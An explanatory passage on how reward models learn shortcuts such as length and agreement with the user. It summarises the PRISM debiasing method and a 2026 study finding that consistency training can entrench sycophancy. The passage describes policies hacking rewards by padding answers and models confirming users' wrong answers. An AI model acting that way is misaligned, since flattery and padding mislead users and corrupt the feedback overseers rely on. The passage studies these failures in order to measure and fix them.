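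If the reward model simply adds the points up, a correct answer of 100 words scores 2.0 + 1.39 = 3.39, and a wrong answer of 300 words scores 3 × 1.39 = 4.17. The padded wrong answer scores higher, although nobody ever preferred such an answer to a short correct one. Length helped predict people's choices in the data, and the reward model applies that correlation to cases the data didn't cover.

Agreement with the user can become a proxy in the same way. If the users in the training prompts are mostly right, the preferred answers mostly agree with them. A reward model that rewards agreement will also favour an answer that confirms a user's mistake. This tendency to agree regardless of the facts is called *sycophancy*.

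Using the reward model to train a policy makes the problem worse. The usual objective is to maximise

average score − β × (distance from the original model)

where β sets how strongly training holds the policy back. Suppose the original model's answers vary in length in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 words, and length has no link with the rest of the score. The best policy under this objective then writes answers that are longer by 139/β words on average. With β = 1, that is 139 extra words, and with β = 0.25 it is 556. Even without further training, generating eight answers and keeping the one with the highest score would add up to about 142 words.

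### The scorer's shortcut and the policy's exploitation

The length bonus is a shortcut in the reward model, and the policy exploits it by padding its answers. Developers often call both problems *reward hacking*, but either can occur without the other.

A policy may never exploit a reward model's length shortcut if β is large or the answers have a word limit. A policy can also exploit a flaw that wasn't learned, such as the bad rule in the checker that accepted multiples of 5. And it can learn a shortcut from a correct reward, as the CoinRun agent did when it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

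The reward model and the policy also need different tests. To test the reward model, the developer can pad an answer without adding information, or change the opinion stated in the prompt, and measure how the score changes. To test the policy, the developer has to compare its answers before and after training. Repairing the reward model after that training does not fix a policy that has already learned to pad its answers.

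### Removing several shortcuts from a reward model

The simplest fix is to penalise one known feature. In the example above, subtracting 1.39 points per 100 words would cancel the length bonus exactly. But this does not correct for agreement or tone, and a policy that can no longer raise its reward by padding its answers may start to flatter users instead.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, tackle several features at once with a method called PRISM. A program measures each answer's length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. Training then minimises

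−ln σ(r_w − r_l − λ₁K) + λ₂R

Here r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and σ is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to their difference. K is close to 1 when the two answers are alike in the measured features and close to 0 when they differ. K makes the reward model separate similar answers more widely, since people must have preferred one of them for some other reason. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the score and each feature in a batch of examples, so it directly penalises a score that rises with length.

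The first of these additions is probably weak. Ye and colleagues never set λ₁ above 0.1, and at that value the gradient from a pair of similar answers with equal scores is weighted by 0.525 instead of 0.5. Most of the effect probably comes from R.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, PRISM was right 87.8% of the time. The next-best method, GRM, reached 87.0% with the same base model, Llama-3 8B. The paper lists ordinary Bradley-Terry training at 83.6%, but that method's four category scores average 84.7%, so PRISM's gain over it is about 3 points.

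RM-Bench is a more direct test because it varies style separately from content. PRISM had the best average there too, at 71.0% against 70.1% for the next best model. But on the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more impressive style, PRISM was right only 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, reached 53.0% on those pairs.

Ye and colleagues also report that PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench, whereas an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. The hard pairs show why this doesn't prove the shortcuts are gone. A reward model whose scores have almost no correlation with style across all answers can still prefer one style when two answers are otherwise close.

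Removing correlations also requires someone to decide which features are spurious. One of the qualities GPT-4o rated was helpfulness, which a reward model should reward. If R covered that rating as well, training would have penalised the reward model for favouring helpful answers. Length is a milder case of the same problem, since some questions need a long answer.

Policies trained with PRISM did better in the researchers' comparison, winning more often against GPT-4 and giving answers of moderate length. Zhang and colleagues take a different approach for reasoning tasks, adding the early-certainty measure to the reward model's score. This lowers an answer's score based on how the model arrived at it rather than how it reads. They report that this improved the reward model's preference for faithful reasoning by 8.28%. The method doesn't require a list of suspect features, but it needs access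 to the internal probabilities of the model that wrote the answer.

### Whether consistency training removes a shortcut

Preferences are expensive to collect, so developers also train models on their own outputs. *Consistency training* teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts, or across repeated attempts at the same prompt. This may reduce reliance on shortcuts, because a model that reacts to an irrelevant cue is inconsistent, but it doesn't ensure that the answers are correct, since a model can be wrong in the same way each time.

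Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested how consistency training affects a model's reliance on a spurious cue. They kept only positive restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative ones that didn't. Open models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned on about 2,000 of these reviews, learned to use the mention of ambiance as a cue for a positive rating. The researchers then applied consistency training and measured how often the models still followed the cue on 4,279 reviews where it was wrong.

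Five of the methods make the model label new examples and then train it on those labels. One method generates three answers and keeps the answer the model is most confident in. These methods didn't systematically remove or strengthen the shortcut. Reliance on the cue fell in 50% of 173 runs, and the average change was close to zero. This is expected because a model that follows the cue produces labels that follow it too, and agreement among its answers doesn't reveal the mistake.

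Two other methods use pairs of prompts, one with a biasing cue and one without. BCT trains the model to answer both prompts as it answers the one without the cue, which is close to the invariance that Veitch and colleagues proposed as a definition. Reliance on the cue fell by 13.2 points on average, and in 14 of 20 runs. ACT instead trains the model to have matching internal states on the two prompts, and reliance rose by 9.5 points. Neither result is statistically significant.

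Both methods also seem to have damaged the models. Averaged over all the experiments, models trained with BCT scored 26% and those trained with ACT scored 28% on MMLU, a four-option general knowledge test where guessing scores about 25%. Models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%. A model that is only guessing will follow the planted cue less often, so the 13-point fall may not reflect a better understanding of reviews.

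Consistency training did entrench agreement with the user. Africa and Mani fine-tuned other models on about 20 problems in which the user proposed the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. These models then also confirmed wrong answers. After consistency training, they did this less often in only 25% of 174 runs. Training the models on their most likely answers, without selection, left the rate almost unchanged, so selection probably caused the increase.

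One suggested explanation is that agreement changes little when the prompt is reworded, so selecting for consistency favours it. Confirmations of wrong answers rose by 19.8 points on average in Llama models without instruction training, but hardly changed in the instruction-trained versions.

Earlier studies found that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute their different result to how the models behaved before training. An ordinary model usually gives a sound answer when the prompt contains no biasing cue, and the training teaches it to give the same answer when a cue is present. Their models were already sycophantic without the cue, so the training taught them to repeat sycophantic answers. A developer should therefore check the model's answers to prompts without the cue before using either method.
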